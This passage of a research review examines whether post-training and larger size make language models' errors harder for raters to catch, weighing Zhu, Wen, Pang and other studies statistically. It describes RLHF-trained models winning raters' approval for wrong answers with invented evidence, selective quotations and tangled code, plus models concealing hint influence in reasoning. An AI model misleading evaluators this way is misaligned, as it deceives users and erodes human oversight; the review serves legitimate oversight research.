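| Experiment by Zhu and colleagues | v_bal | Share caught of the errors missed without the justification | Wrong-answer half | Right-answer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of training stages | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.936 |
| Comparison of seven models | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.637 | 0.940 |
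| Starting point for rewriting experiments | 0.757 | 0.424 | 0.626 | 0.889 |

The scores differ by 0.082, more than the 0.031 by which DPO lowered Tulu's v_bal on GSM8K. In the wrong-answer half they differ by 0.117, more than any of the eight falls after DPO. As their main example of errors becoming harder to detect, Zhu and colleagues report that the share of previously missed errors that raters caught fell from 0.717 to 0.602. But that share varies by 0.232 between experiments on one unchanged model. OLMo's final score on GSM8K also varies, from 0.781 to 0.736.

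Zhu and colleagues don't explain the differences. Accuracy is identical in the first two experiments, which suggests that the raters' verdicts changed while the answers stayed the same, but separate samples of answers may also have contributed. On MATH500, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, both models have the same v_bal in the first two experiments. The third experiment includes two of these benchmarks, and Tulu's scores on them differ from the earlier ones by less than 0.01. The scores vary mostly on GSM8K, where the final models make few mistakes, so each wrong answer has a larger effect on v_bal.

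If the researchers rated all four checkpoints in one run, whatever shifted the scores between experiments probably affected each stage similarly, so the comparison between stages could still be sound. Using the lowest score for the final Tulu model shrinks its gain in v_bal over the base model on GSM8K from 0.102 to 0.020 and increases the loss in its wrong-answer half from 0.057 to 0.174. The finding that post-training didn't help raters catch errors still holds, but the size of its overall benefit is much less certain. The slight recovery after RLVR is the least reliable result, since its average of 0.015 is about an eighth of the spread between experiments.

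### Are the explanations more convincing, or the remaining errors harder?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation makes all responses more fluent, which removes cues that would have helped people recognise justifications for wrong answers. They didn't test this separately from DPO's other effects, such as changing which questions the model gets wrong.

Tulu makes 341 errors per 1,000 GSM8K answers after SFT and 178 after DPO. Suppose that DPO corrected 163 errors that raters would have caught 88% of the time, and left the other 178 unchanged, with raters catching 71% of them. The wrong-answer half, treated as a plain catch rate, would then fall from about 0.79 to 0.71, the same as the observed fall, even though no explanation had become more convincing. Splitting by answer-only verdict removes only part of this effect.

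But the size of the fall doesn't closely track the number of errors removed. DPO raised OLMo's accuracy on MMLU-Pro only from 0.259 to 0.273, yet the wrong-answer half fell by 0.046, the second-largest loss of the eight. RLVR removed a third of Tulu's remaining errors on GSM8K, yet the wrong-answer half rose. So harder leftover questions probably don't explain the whole fall. They could still explain much of it, because accuracy shows only the net change, and DPO may have corrected some answers while spoiling others.

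Wen and colleagues compared only questions that both versions of a model had got wrong. If the four checkpoints answered the same questions, this method would show whether raters find a wrong answer to a given question harder to reject after DPO.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing fluency. They had Tulu rewrite finished explanations in a formal, professional style, instructing it to keep the reasoning and answer the same. On GSM8K, this lowered the wrong-answer half for all three models whose answers it rewrote, by between 0.04 and 0.08, about as much as DPO did. On MATH500, it lowered the score by about 0.02 for two models and raised it by 0.07 for the third. Polished prose can therefore make errors harder for these raters to spot, but it doesn't do so reliably.

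There is separate evidence that training for approval can change a model's prose in ways that might mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) also became more frequent on its Marketplace benchmark. The study did not measure whether readers caught fewer errors as a result. It also concerns RLHF, whereas Ai2's checkpoints were trained with DPO.

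### Other studies that compare training stages

Several papers from 2026 follow related properties through post-training, but they measure model behaviour or the results of automated checks, not how well readers check answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the older Tülu 3 8B, which shares its SFT and DPO checkpoints with Tulu 3.1. The researchers asked 22,267 short factual questions at each stage and recorded the probability the model assigned to its own answer, averaged over tokens. They counted an answer as near-certain if that probability was at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

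| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong among near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Each stage raises the probability the model assigns to both its right and wrong answers, but this probability rises faster for the wrong ones. A system that passes near-certain answers without review and sends the rest to a person would let through more errors after every stage. Warnings to readers based on these probabilities would also miss more of the mistakes.

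However, the study has little to do with justifications, because its answers are about three tokens long and come with no explanation. Users also don't normally see token probabilities. The study's counts vary between analyses. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Huang and colleagues report 38, 63 and 23 near-certain errors on what they describe as the same questions, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size. In their study, near-certain errors increase again after RLVR, but the raters in Zhu and colleagues' study became slightly better at catching errors at that stage. These results are compatible because a model can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer while giving an explanation that exposes the mistake.

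A smaller experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) had similar results for confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained 4-billion-parameter model, separately with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. Each DPO pair contrasted the correct label with a random wrong one or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty response. These pairs did not reflect any human preference for fluent prose, so DPO can evidently make confidence a less reliable cue even without that preference.

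Faithfulness shows a similar change between SFT and DPO. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models in the newer OLMo 3 family concealed the influence of a hint in the prompt more often after DPO than after SFT. The rate changed little after RLVR.

DPO can also make a model's work easier to check, at least for a machine. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to reason in a formal language that a program can verify. In its 27-billion-parameter model, adding DPO after SFT raised the rate of verified-correct answers by 0.046 and improved reliability. Writing style doesn't affect a formal checker's result. The losses in Ai2's models may therefore come from the particular responses that their training preferred and from raters whom prose can sway, rather than from DPO's method of comparing pairs.

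## Do people catch more errors after a model has been trained by reinforcement learning?

Zhu and colleagues found a drop in caught errors after DPO, but their judges were three small language models. Two other studies asked people to judge a model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, and in both, people caught a smaller share of the errors afterwards. Wen and colleagues trained their models to win approval, which can reward a persuasive mistake, while Pang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. If people do worse under both kinds of reward, the problem isn't limited to training on human preferences.

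### Two tasks and three rewards

In their 2024 study, Wen and colleagues used models that are now several generations old. They started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for reading comprehension and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. They fine-tuned each model on examples of its task (SFT) and then trained it further with PPO, so "before" here means after SFT but before PPO.

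The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long. The researchers cut each question's four options down to two, the right one and the wrong one that got the most votes from people. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which averages 34 unit tests per problem. Each test runs a program on a set input and compares the result with the expected one. A program counted as right only if it passed every test.

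The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained a general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgments of answers and arguments like those the model would produce.

No collection of human verdicts on programs was large enough to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

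The raters were more careful than most people who compare chatbot replies. For the reading task, the researchers used the freelance site Upwork to hire 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a training round. They dropped people who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

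### What the raters missed

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three setups, but people approved of more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers accepted | Raters' overall error rate | False acceptance, on questions both versions got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
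| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, the raters would have done better by tossing a coin.

The approval and error figures also show where the extra approval went. Let R be the share of all answers that are right and accepted, W the share that are wrong and accepted, and p the model's accuracy. Then

approval = R + W

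error rate = (p − R) + W

If accuracy stays the same, the share of answers that are wrong but accepted rises by half the sum of the changes in approval and in people's error rate, and the share that are right and accepted rises by half the difference. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 ≈ 14 points more wrong programs accepted, and (14.3 − 14.4) / 2 ≈ 0 points more right ones. For reading with the general reward, accepted wrong answers rise by about 8 points and accepted right answers by 1. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rise by about 11 points and accepted right answers fall by about 5. Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong answers, so people hadn't simply become more lenient, as the model raters seemed to after DPO. A small gain in accuracy would shift each result by half the size of the gain, which wouldn't change this conclusion.

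The reading task isolates the effect of the model's argument unusually well. Each question had only two options, so when the model got a question wrong both before and after training, it gave the same wrong answer. Raters saw the same question, passage and answer, and only the argument differed. The rise in false acceptance from 46.7% to 70.2% therefore can't come from the model's remaining errors being on harder questions, though that may explain part of the losses in v_bal. The control is weaker for programming, because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain quite different bugs.

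Each sample of 250 questions included about 100 that both versions got wrong. With one verdict on each, the standard error of the before-and-after difference is about 7 percentage points. The two rises for reading are therefore about 3.5 standard errors and the rise for programming is 2.7, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them. Luck in the choice of raters is harder to dismiss for programming. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after the model was trained, but a test across raters gave a barely significant p-value of 0.049. For reading, more than 70% of raters did worse after training with either reward, with a p-value of 0.003 for each.

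The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the answers changed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious faults. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and others cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments defended one option consistently. They still contained invented evidence and selective quotations, but the raters found this evidence more convincing. Errors in causal reasoning also became subtler. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

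Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time) and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. Raters accepted one such program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for its problem, although they recognized that the earlier model's attempt, which passed 58.3%, was wrong.

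This outcome is close to what the training rewarded, which was passing two easy tests. The raters judged programs mainly by writing a few easy tests of their own. Their tests weren't in the training data, so the programs had to do well on easy tests in general, but the result still depends on how closely the reward resembled the raters' checks. A rater who tried large or awkward inputs would presumably have caught more errors.

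### Would ordinary training have the same effect?

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") and say that it arises under a standard RLHF pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that the pipeline was standard. They had planned to build on the study, but found problems in its code that would have pushed the model towards persuasion.

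Both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the passage. They could not check the argument against the text, so they could only reward how plausible it sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

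During training, the language model saw only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut it off after fewer than 500 of about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that they didn't contain enough to settle 88.6% of the training questions. A model in this position can do little better than guess, so training could improve only its argument. In their reruns, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, which explains why accuracy stayed near 50%.

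To see how much this mattered, they repeated the training with the general reward. When they used the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

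The rerun changes what the study can show about accuracy more than what it can show about readers, because Chandna and colleagues ran no human trial. About 30% of their model's answers were still wrong, and people might have caught a larger or smaller share of these errors than before training. A reward model that can read the passage should penalise invented quotations, so there is some reason to expect an improvement, but accuracy alone can't confirm that people caught a larger share.

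The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed with the criticism. They describe the work as a model organism, a deliberately flawed system built to study a fault, and say they intended the reward to be weak. They never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They also argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that real raters with little time can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier work this setup drew on also lacked the full text, but had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

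Both sides are partly right, because they defend different claims. The experiment shows that people accept more wrong answers when a model is trained on rewards from a judge who can't check its arguments, but it doesn't show that RLHF has this effect when the judge can check them. It's unclear how often real training resembles the flawed setup. Chatbot Arena voters are untrained and anonymous, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may spend as little as a minute on a comparison, so many of their votes probably do reward answers for sounding plausible. However, any developer would consider it a serious defect if the reward model never received the document under discussion, and would try to fix it.

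This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues say they'd be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that task. The reward was based on two easy tests rather than human approval, so the experiment is arguably better evidence about reinforcement learning with a poor test suite than about preference data.

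The time limits were longer than a casual user would spend checking an answer and shorter than a careful user would. The raters had three minutes for the passage, question and argument together, though a passage of 5,000 tokens alone takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Three minutes is a long time for someone comparing chatbot replies, but far too short for a lawyer checking a summary of a contract. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, but the interface blocked copying to stop them from asking ChatGPT for a verdict, which a programmer at work is free to do. The study didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell from it whether the extra false acceptances would disappear if people had more time.

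### Rewarding correct answers instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with one that the model earned only by choosing the right option or passing every unit test. People then judged its output on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, depending on the task. False acceptance increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

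On programs, the raters also became more confident and better calibrated, which is the study's most favourable result for reinforcement learning. The improvement on the reading task is less impressive than it looks. The reward for that task covered only the chosen option, the arguments remained unconvincing, and many raters marked "unsure". An unsure verdict counted as a rejection, so it kept down the acceptance of wrong answers even when raters had found no mistake, and it also kept down the acceptance of right answers.

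Rewarding a model for correctness can make its answers harder for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues found this with mathematics solutions, and Pang and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures.

### Errors that are easy or hard to see

Pang and colleagues built a dataset of 2,728 items to train models that answer questions about images and to learn which mistakes people would notice. Each item has an image, a question and a reference answer. Sixty-five volunteers aged 18 to 60 supplied the five timed judgements per item, and an unanswered item counted as a mistake. Under the rule described earlier, which combines the number of correct verdicts with response time, 1,114 items were classified as containing an obvious error and 715 an elusive one. The other 899 contain no error, so a model can't succeed by rejecting everything.

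Errors about the same image can be easy or hard to catch. In a picture of a boy with a goose, all the volunteers rejected a claim about a toy gun that wasn't there, but only 40% rejected a claim that his pacifier was a blue candy.

The labels are rough, mainly because five people are a small panel. Take an error that 60% of people would catch. The chance that at least four of five catch it, which makes it obvious, is

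5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

The chance that at most two people catch the error, which would make it elusive, is about 0.32. The same error could therefore be placed in either category with nearly equal probability. The response-time rule affects the labels less. When Pang and colleagues varied its 12-second threshold between 8 and 16 seconds, at most 4.9% of the labels changed. Such noise mixes the two groups, so the true difference between errors that people see and errors that they miss is probably larger than the difference between the labelled sets.

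The researchers then trained three image-reading models with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Training skips questions where all eight answers are correct or all eight are incorrect, because there is nothing to compare. The reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the reference answer, not on whether people approve of it. When the wording differs, another model judges whether the two agree.

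DAPO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the one model whose errors people later judged, from 53.38% to 80.63% on items with obvious errors. On items with elusive errors, which people overlook, it raised accuracy from 32.72% to 56.82%.

### What people caught in the descriptions

The human test used mistakes the model had made itself when describing the same images before and after training. The researchers compared the descriptions with the images and picked 100 sentences with errors from each version. Ten people, who didn't know which version had written a sentence, judged whether it matched its image. They caught 70.0% of the errors from before training and 60.0% of those from after it. They also took slightly longer on the sentences from after training, averaging 13.15 seconds compared with 12.39.

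The published results include no margin of error. A lower bound on the precision comes from treating each sentence as a single observation, as if everyone either caught its error or missed it. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.067

and the gap of 10 points is 1.5 standard errors, which chance would match or exceed about one time in seven. If all ten people judged every sentence and their verdicts were independent, the gap would be nearly five standard errors. People looking at the same picture tend to miss the same things, so the lower figure is likely to be closer to the truth than the higher one. The result points to a loss without establishing it.

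The way the researchers obtained the sentences adds to the uncertainty. To produce more errors, they prompted the model to describe each image boldly and to make specific guesses about blurred or hidden details. A user who asks for a plain description would get fewer guesses and perhaps errors of another kind. The sample also excludes any mistake the researchers missed. If training produced more of those, the true loss is larger than 10 points.

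The test measures only the catch rate. There was one correct sentence for every ten with an error, and the researchers left the correct ones out of the results. Because the participants didn't know the source, a general habit of rejecting would probably have affected both versions alike, so the comparison still has some value. But without knowing whether people also changed how often they accepted correct descriptions, we can't tell whether the errors were better concealed or people had become more trusting in general.

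### Different mistakes before and after training

Unlike the reading task, this test compared different sets of errors before and after training. DAPO removed many of the model's mistakes, especially those that were easy to see. On the dataset's questions, the error rate fell by 58% for items with obvious errors and by 36% for items with elusive errors. If the test questions contain the two kinds of item in the same proportion as the whole dataset, elusive items account for 48% of the model's mistakes on the test before training and 59% after.

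As with Tulu's errors after DPO, that shift alone could lower the catch rate. If people catch 90% of obvious errors and 40% of elusive ones, the catch rate would fall by 0.11 × 50, or about 5 points, which is half of the observed drop. This estimate is rough because the two catch rates are invented and the descriptions may contain a different mixture of errors from the questions. Still, it shows that a reward for correctness could lower the catch rate without teaching the model to persuade anyone.

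The two studies support different conclusions. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues held the wrong answer fixed and found that new arguments for it fooled more people, which is good evidence about persuasion under a reward that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Pang and colleagues used a reward that does, and their result concerns the errors that remain after training. It may reflect a change in which mistakes the model makes, how it words them, or both. Separating these explanations would require people to judge both versions' descriptions of the same misread detail.

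Neither study is enough to estimate how much reinforcement learning generally reduces the share of errors people catch. Each setup tested one trained model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two tasks with the most reliable results, reading and programming, used rewards that few developers would choose today. The direction of the effect also varies. In the programming task, rewarding full correctness left raters more confident and better calibrated. In the image study, people caught 77.2% of the errors from a third version, which Pang and colleagues trained with heavier penalties for mistakes on details that people tend to miss. However, that version was also more accurate than the one trained with DAPO alone.

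## Do larger and more capable models give answers that are easier to check?

Besides following two models through post-training, Zhu and colleagues compared seven finished models, using the same three model raters and four benchmarks, plus TruthfulQA. Three are small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The researchers call the other four (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4) frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. They report that on all five benchmarks the most accurate models tend to have the lowest v_bal.

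The table shows one small model and two of the frontier models, with the two halves calculated as before.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong-answer half | Right-answer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OLMo 2 7B | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.596 | 0.924 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959 | 0.569 | 0.168 | 0.971 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.972 | 0.640 | 0.326 | 0.954 |
| MATH500 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.329 | 0.765 | 0.809 | 0.722 |
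| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.985 | 0.567 | 0.151 | 0.984 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.870 |
| MMLU | OLMo 2 7B | 0.563 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.648 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.833 | 0.563 | 0.164 | 0.964 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.260 | 0.920 |

The raters accepted nearly everything DeepSeek-V3 wrote, right or wrong, so its v_bal is close to 0.5, the score a rater would get by accepting every answer. On MMLU, they caught 5.2% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, and still rejected only 27.5% of the errors they had caught that way. The overall share of errors they caught lies between these two rates, so it was at most 27.5%. For OLMo 2 7B, the two rates were 47.9% and 84.4%, so the raters caught at least 47.9% of its errors.

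The other frontier models mostly show the same pattern. On MMLU, the wrong-answer half of v_bal averages 0.58 for the three small models and 0.26 for the four frontier models. On MMLU-Pro, the averages are 0.66 and 0.37. The full v_bal score falls much less, from 0.64 to 0.58 on MMLU and from 0.67 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, because the raters also accepted more of the frontier models' right answers.

### Size, accuracy and a handful of errors

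The two groups differ in more than size. One of the frontier models, Qwen3, is also small. Zhu and colleagues list it as Qwen3-8B, which has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3.1 8B. The models also come from different companies, which used different data and post-training. The closest comparison within one company is between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and its much larger successor, Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has a lower v_bal on three benchmarks and a higher one on two, while the wrong-answer half of v_bal is lower on four of the five. That fits the idea that errors become harder to catch, but Meta changed much more than size between the two models.

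Accuracy doesn't predict the scores well either. On MMLU, Qwen3 and Grok 4 have almost the same accuracy (0.712 and 0.716), but the wrong-answer halves of their scores are 0.497 and 0.136. OLMo 2 7B has the highest v_bal only on MMLU, although Zhu and colleagues write that weaker models such as OLMo often have the highest. Llama 3.1 8B leads on GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500, Tulu 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3 on TruthfulQA.

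On MATH500, the negative relation between accuracy and v_bal depends entirely on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. Without them, v_bal is 0.765 for the least accurate model, OLMo, and 0.833 for the most accurate, Maverick. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.0% and 98.5% of the questions correctly, which on 200 questions leaves four wrong answers and three. Suppose raters would catch 60% of a model's errors in the long run. The chance that they catch at most one of four is

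0.4⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.18

so a very low score on so few errors isn't strong evidence of anything.

As in the comparison of training stages, the scores probably rest on several answers per question. One of DeepSeek-V3's group scores on MATH500 is 0.014, which is too low for a group of only three wrong answers, where the lowest possible score above zero, averaged over three raters, would be 1/9. But repeated answers to the same question often share a mistake, so they add little information. Some groups may also have been empty. Qwen3's published v_bal on GSM8K is 0.653, although its four group scores average 0.602. This is the only one of the 35 results where the two figures differ by more than rounding, and the difference could arise if one rater had no answers in one of the groups.

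### When the answer key is wrong

On GSM8K, the frontier models make so few errors that mistakes in the benchmark itself matter. *GSM8K-Platinum* (Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version of the test, re-examined the questions on which at least one leading model disagreed with the answer key, removed 110 of the 1,319 questions as ambiguous or faulty, and corrected the key for a few others. A random sample of 200 original questions would contain about 17 of the removed ones. According to the original key, Qwen3 makes about four errors in 200 answers, Maverick six and DeepSeek-V3 eight. Many of these "errors" could therefore be reasonable answers to faulty questions. GPT-5.2's second check would still have marked them wrong, because it compared each answer with the same key.

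A rater who accepts such an answer is right, but the score treats the verdict as a false acceptance. Let f be the share of supposed errors that are actually right, t the share of real errors that raters catch, and r the share of right answers that they accept. Then

measured catch rate = (1 − f) × t + f × (1 − r)

On GSM8K, raters caught an average of 64% of the small models' wrong answers. Suppose they caught the frontier models' real errors at the same rate and accepted 95% of right answers, but 60% of the frontier answers marked wrong were actually right. Raters would then appear to catch about 29% of the frontier models' errors (0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 5%), close to the actual average of 26%. The same faulty questions would lower the small models' rate much less, because those models make between 24 and 49 errors per 200 answers. The GSM8K results could therefore look much as they do even if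 the frontier models' real errors were no harder to catch than the small models'.

MMLU is a better test because every model makes many errors on it. DeepSeek-V3 gets about 33 of 200 questions wrong and OLMo about 87. With one answer per question and errors split evenly between the two groups, the gap between their wrong-answer halves is more than six standard errors. Mistakes in the answer key could not plausibly explain this gap, because by the formula above, about 80% of DeepSeek-V3's supposed errors, or 13% of all its answers, would have to be right.

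A different grading problem may affect Grok 4. It is one of the largest models in the comparison, yet it does no better on MMLU than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. The grading program may have failed to find the chosen letter in some of Grok 4's correct responses and counted them as wrong. Raters who accepted those responses would again look as if they had been fooled. This is only a guess, since Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the program failed, but it would help explain why Grok 4 has the lowest v_bal on all three multiple-choice tests.

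The loss on MMLU is therefore probably real for DeepSeek-V3 and these raters, which are small models required to answer immediately. They accept most of the mistakes in its explanations. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3's size caused the loss, or that people would do the same as the raters.

### Earlier studies of size

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known earlier study of this question with people. It followed the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using models that are now several generations old, as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. The early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Later models usually gave an answer, and their wrong answers tended to look sensible. People who checked the answers often overlooked the errors, even on difficult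 questions.

This finding partly reflects how many wrong answers readers see. Suppose two models each fail to answer 100 questions correctly. The older one declines to answer 60 of them and gets 40 wrong, while the newer one declines 10 and gets 90 wrong. A reader who catches half of all wrong answers will miss 20 from the older model and 45 from the newer one, even though the two models' errors are equally easy to catch. A measure such as v_bal, which depends only on how raters judge the answers they see, would not capture this change.

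*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, examined how easy it is to criticise a model's output, mainly using text summaries. Larger models produced output that was harder to critique, but on most tasks they were also better at critiquing their own output. Writing a valid criticism and deciding whether an answer is right are different tasks, but both depend on finding the flaw.

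In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on facts from a structured database, so they could tell whether a false statement contradicted something in the training data. Larger models trained for longer made fewer false statements, but the remaining ones were harder for automatic detectors, which were themselves models, to spot. Because the researchers varied model size while keeping the source of the facts constant, this is better evidence about size than a comparison of commercial models. However, the study did not directly measure how well human readers could spot the false statements.

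The share of unsupported claims can rise over the course of a long answer, which matters to anyone who checks only part of it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this rise in long factual answers. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 63.0% unsupported claims at the start of an answer to about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 13.9%. The largest, with 32 billion, went from 11.1% to about 28%, a relative increase of 152.8%.

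The 32-billion-parameter model is far more accurate than the smallest model at both the start and the end of an answer, although the paper describes bigger models as less reliable. The opening of an answer is a fair sample of the rest with the smallest model, but less so with the larger one. A reader who checked the first few claims from the larger model would find about one in nine unsupported, and would badly underestimate the share near the end.

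Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, an automatic warning signal that measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. For unsupported claims that began a run of fabrications, its average value fell from 0.365 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.255 in the 8-billion-parameter model. For unsupported claims that immediately followed another, it fell from 0.264 to 0.167. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more fabrications from the larger model. But the signal may also be lower on the larger model's true claims, in which case a lower threshold could catch some of those fabrications. The study is a single-author preprint, and no people rated the answers.

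### Do raters miss more errors from stronger models on the same problems?

A stronger model usually makes its mistakes on harder questions, so a fair comparison should use the same questions for every model. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 models judged one another's work. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from each model. To compare how often raters rejected wrong answers, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

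Raters still rejected far fewer of the errors that came from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The general trend was the same for factual knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and with nearly all the raters. Raters already accepted right answers at a high rate, which rose only a little for stronger models. The pattern resembles the one in Zhu and colleagues' seven models, though the raters and method were different. Here the raters wrote out their reasoning before every verdict, so a lack of opportunity to reason can't fully explain their leniency.

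Zhou and colleagues examined the wrong solutions to see why raters missed stronger models' errors. Weaker models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. In stronger models' solutions, an early mistake, such as a missed case, tended to carry consistently through the rest, so the solution looked well ordered. Surface errors were less common in solutions from more capable models, according to labels from a model judge. The researchers also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often raters rejected wrong answers to it. That counts against the idea that raters miss stronger models' errors only because the errors fall on harder problems.

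However, restricting the comparison to problems that all models got wrong introduces its own bias. If a problem's answer key is wrong, every model is likely to be marked wrong on it, so the problem has a good chance of entering the comparison. A strong model will usually give the true answer to such a problem, and a good rater will accept it even though it counts as an error. A weak model will more often give an answer that really is wrong. The restriction therefore controls for difficulty but gives more weight to mistakes in the key. The fall from 68% to 17% is probably too large for this bias to explain all of it, but without a cleaned set of problems we can't say how much would remain.

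The study also shows that other effects can easily be mistaken for a difference in verifiability. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the 27-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. A filter narrows such gaps even when it treats both models alike, because the weaker model has more errors to remove, so this result does not by itself show that GPT-4o found the smaller model's errors much easier to catch. Suppose two models are right 60% and 70% of the time, and a rater accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones from each. The accepted answers are then right 77% and 84% of the time, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.

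That is a reduction of about 30%, even though the errors are equally detectable. Across whole datasets, filtering reduced most gaps between weaker and stronger models by 30% to 50%, so much of the effect may be arithmetic. The direct measurements of how often raters rejected wrong answers are better evidence.

### How much depends on the reader?

In all these comparisons, the raters may have been too weak for the models they were judging. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had weaker and stronger raters judge the same solutions, which provides a way to test this. They collected 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to solve them step by step. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts, most with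 advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours judging each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, so the labels don't depend on matching a final answer to a key.

Each of the three models then judged the steps. The table shows the share of wrong steps each model caught. The numbers of wrong steps are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rater | Wrong steps by Claude Sonnet 4 (400) | Wrong steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro (181) | Wrong steps by GPT-5 (199) |
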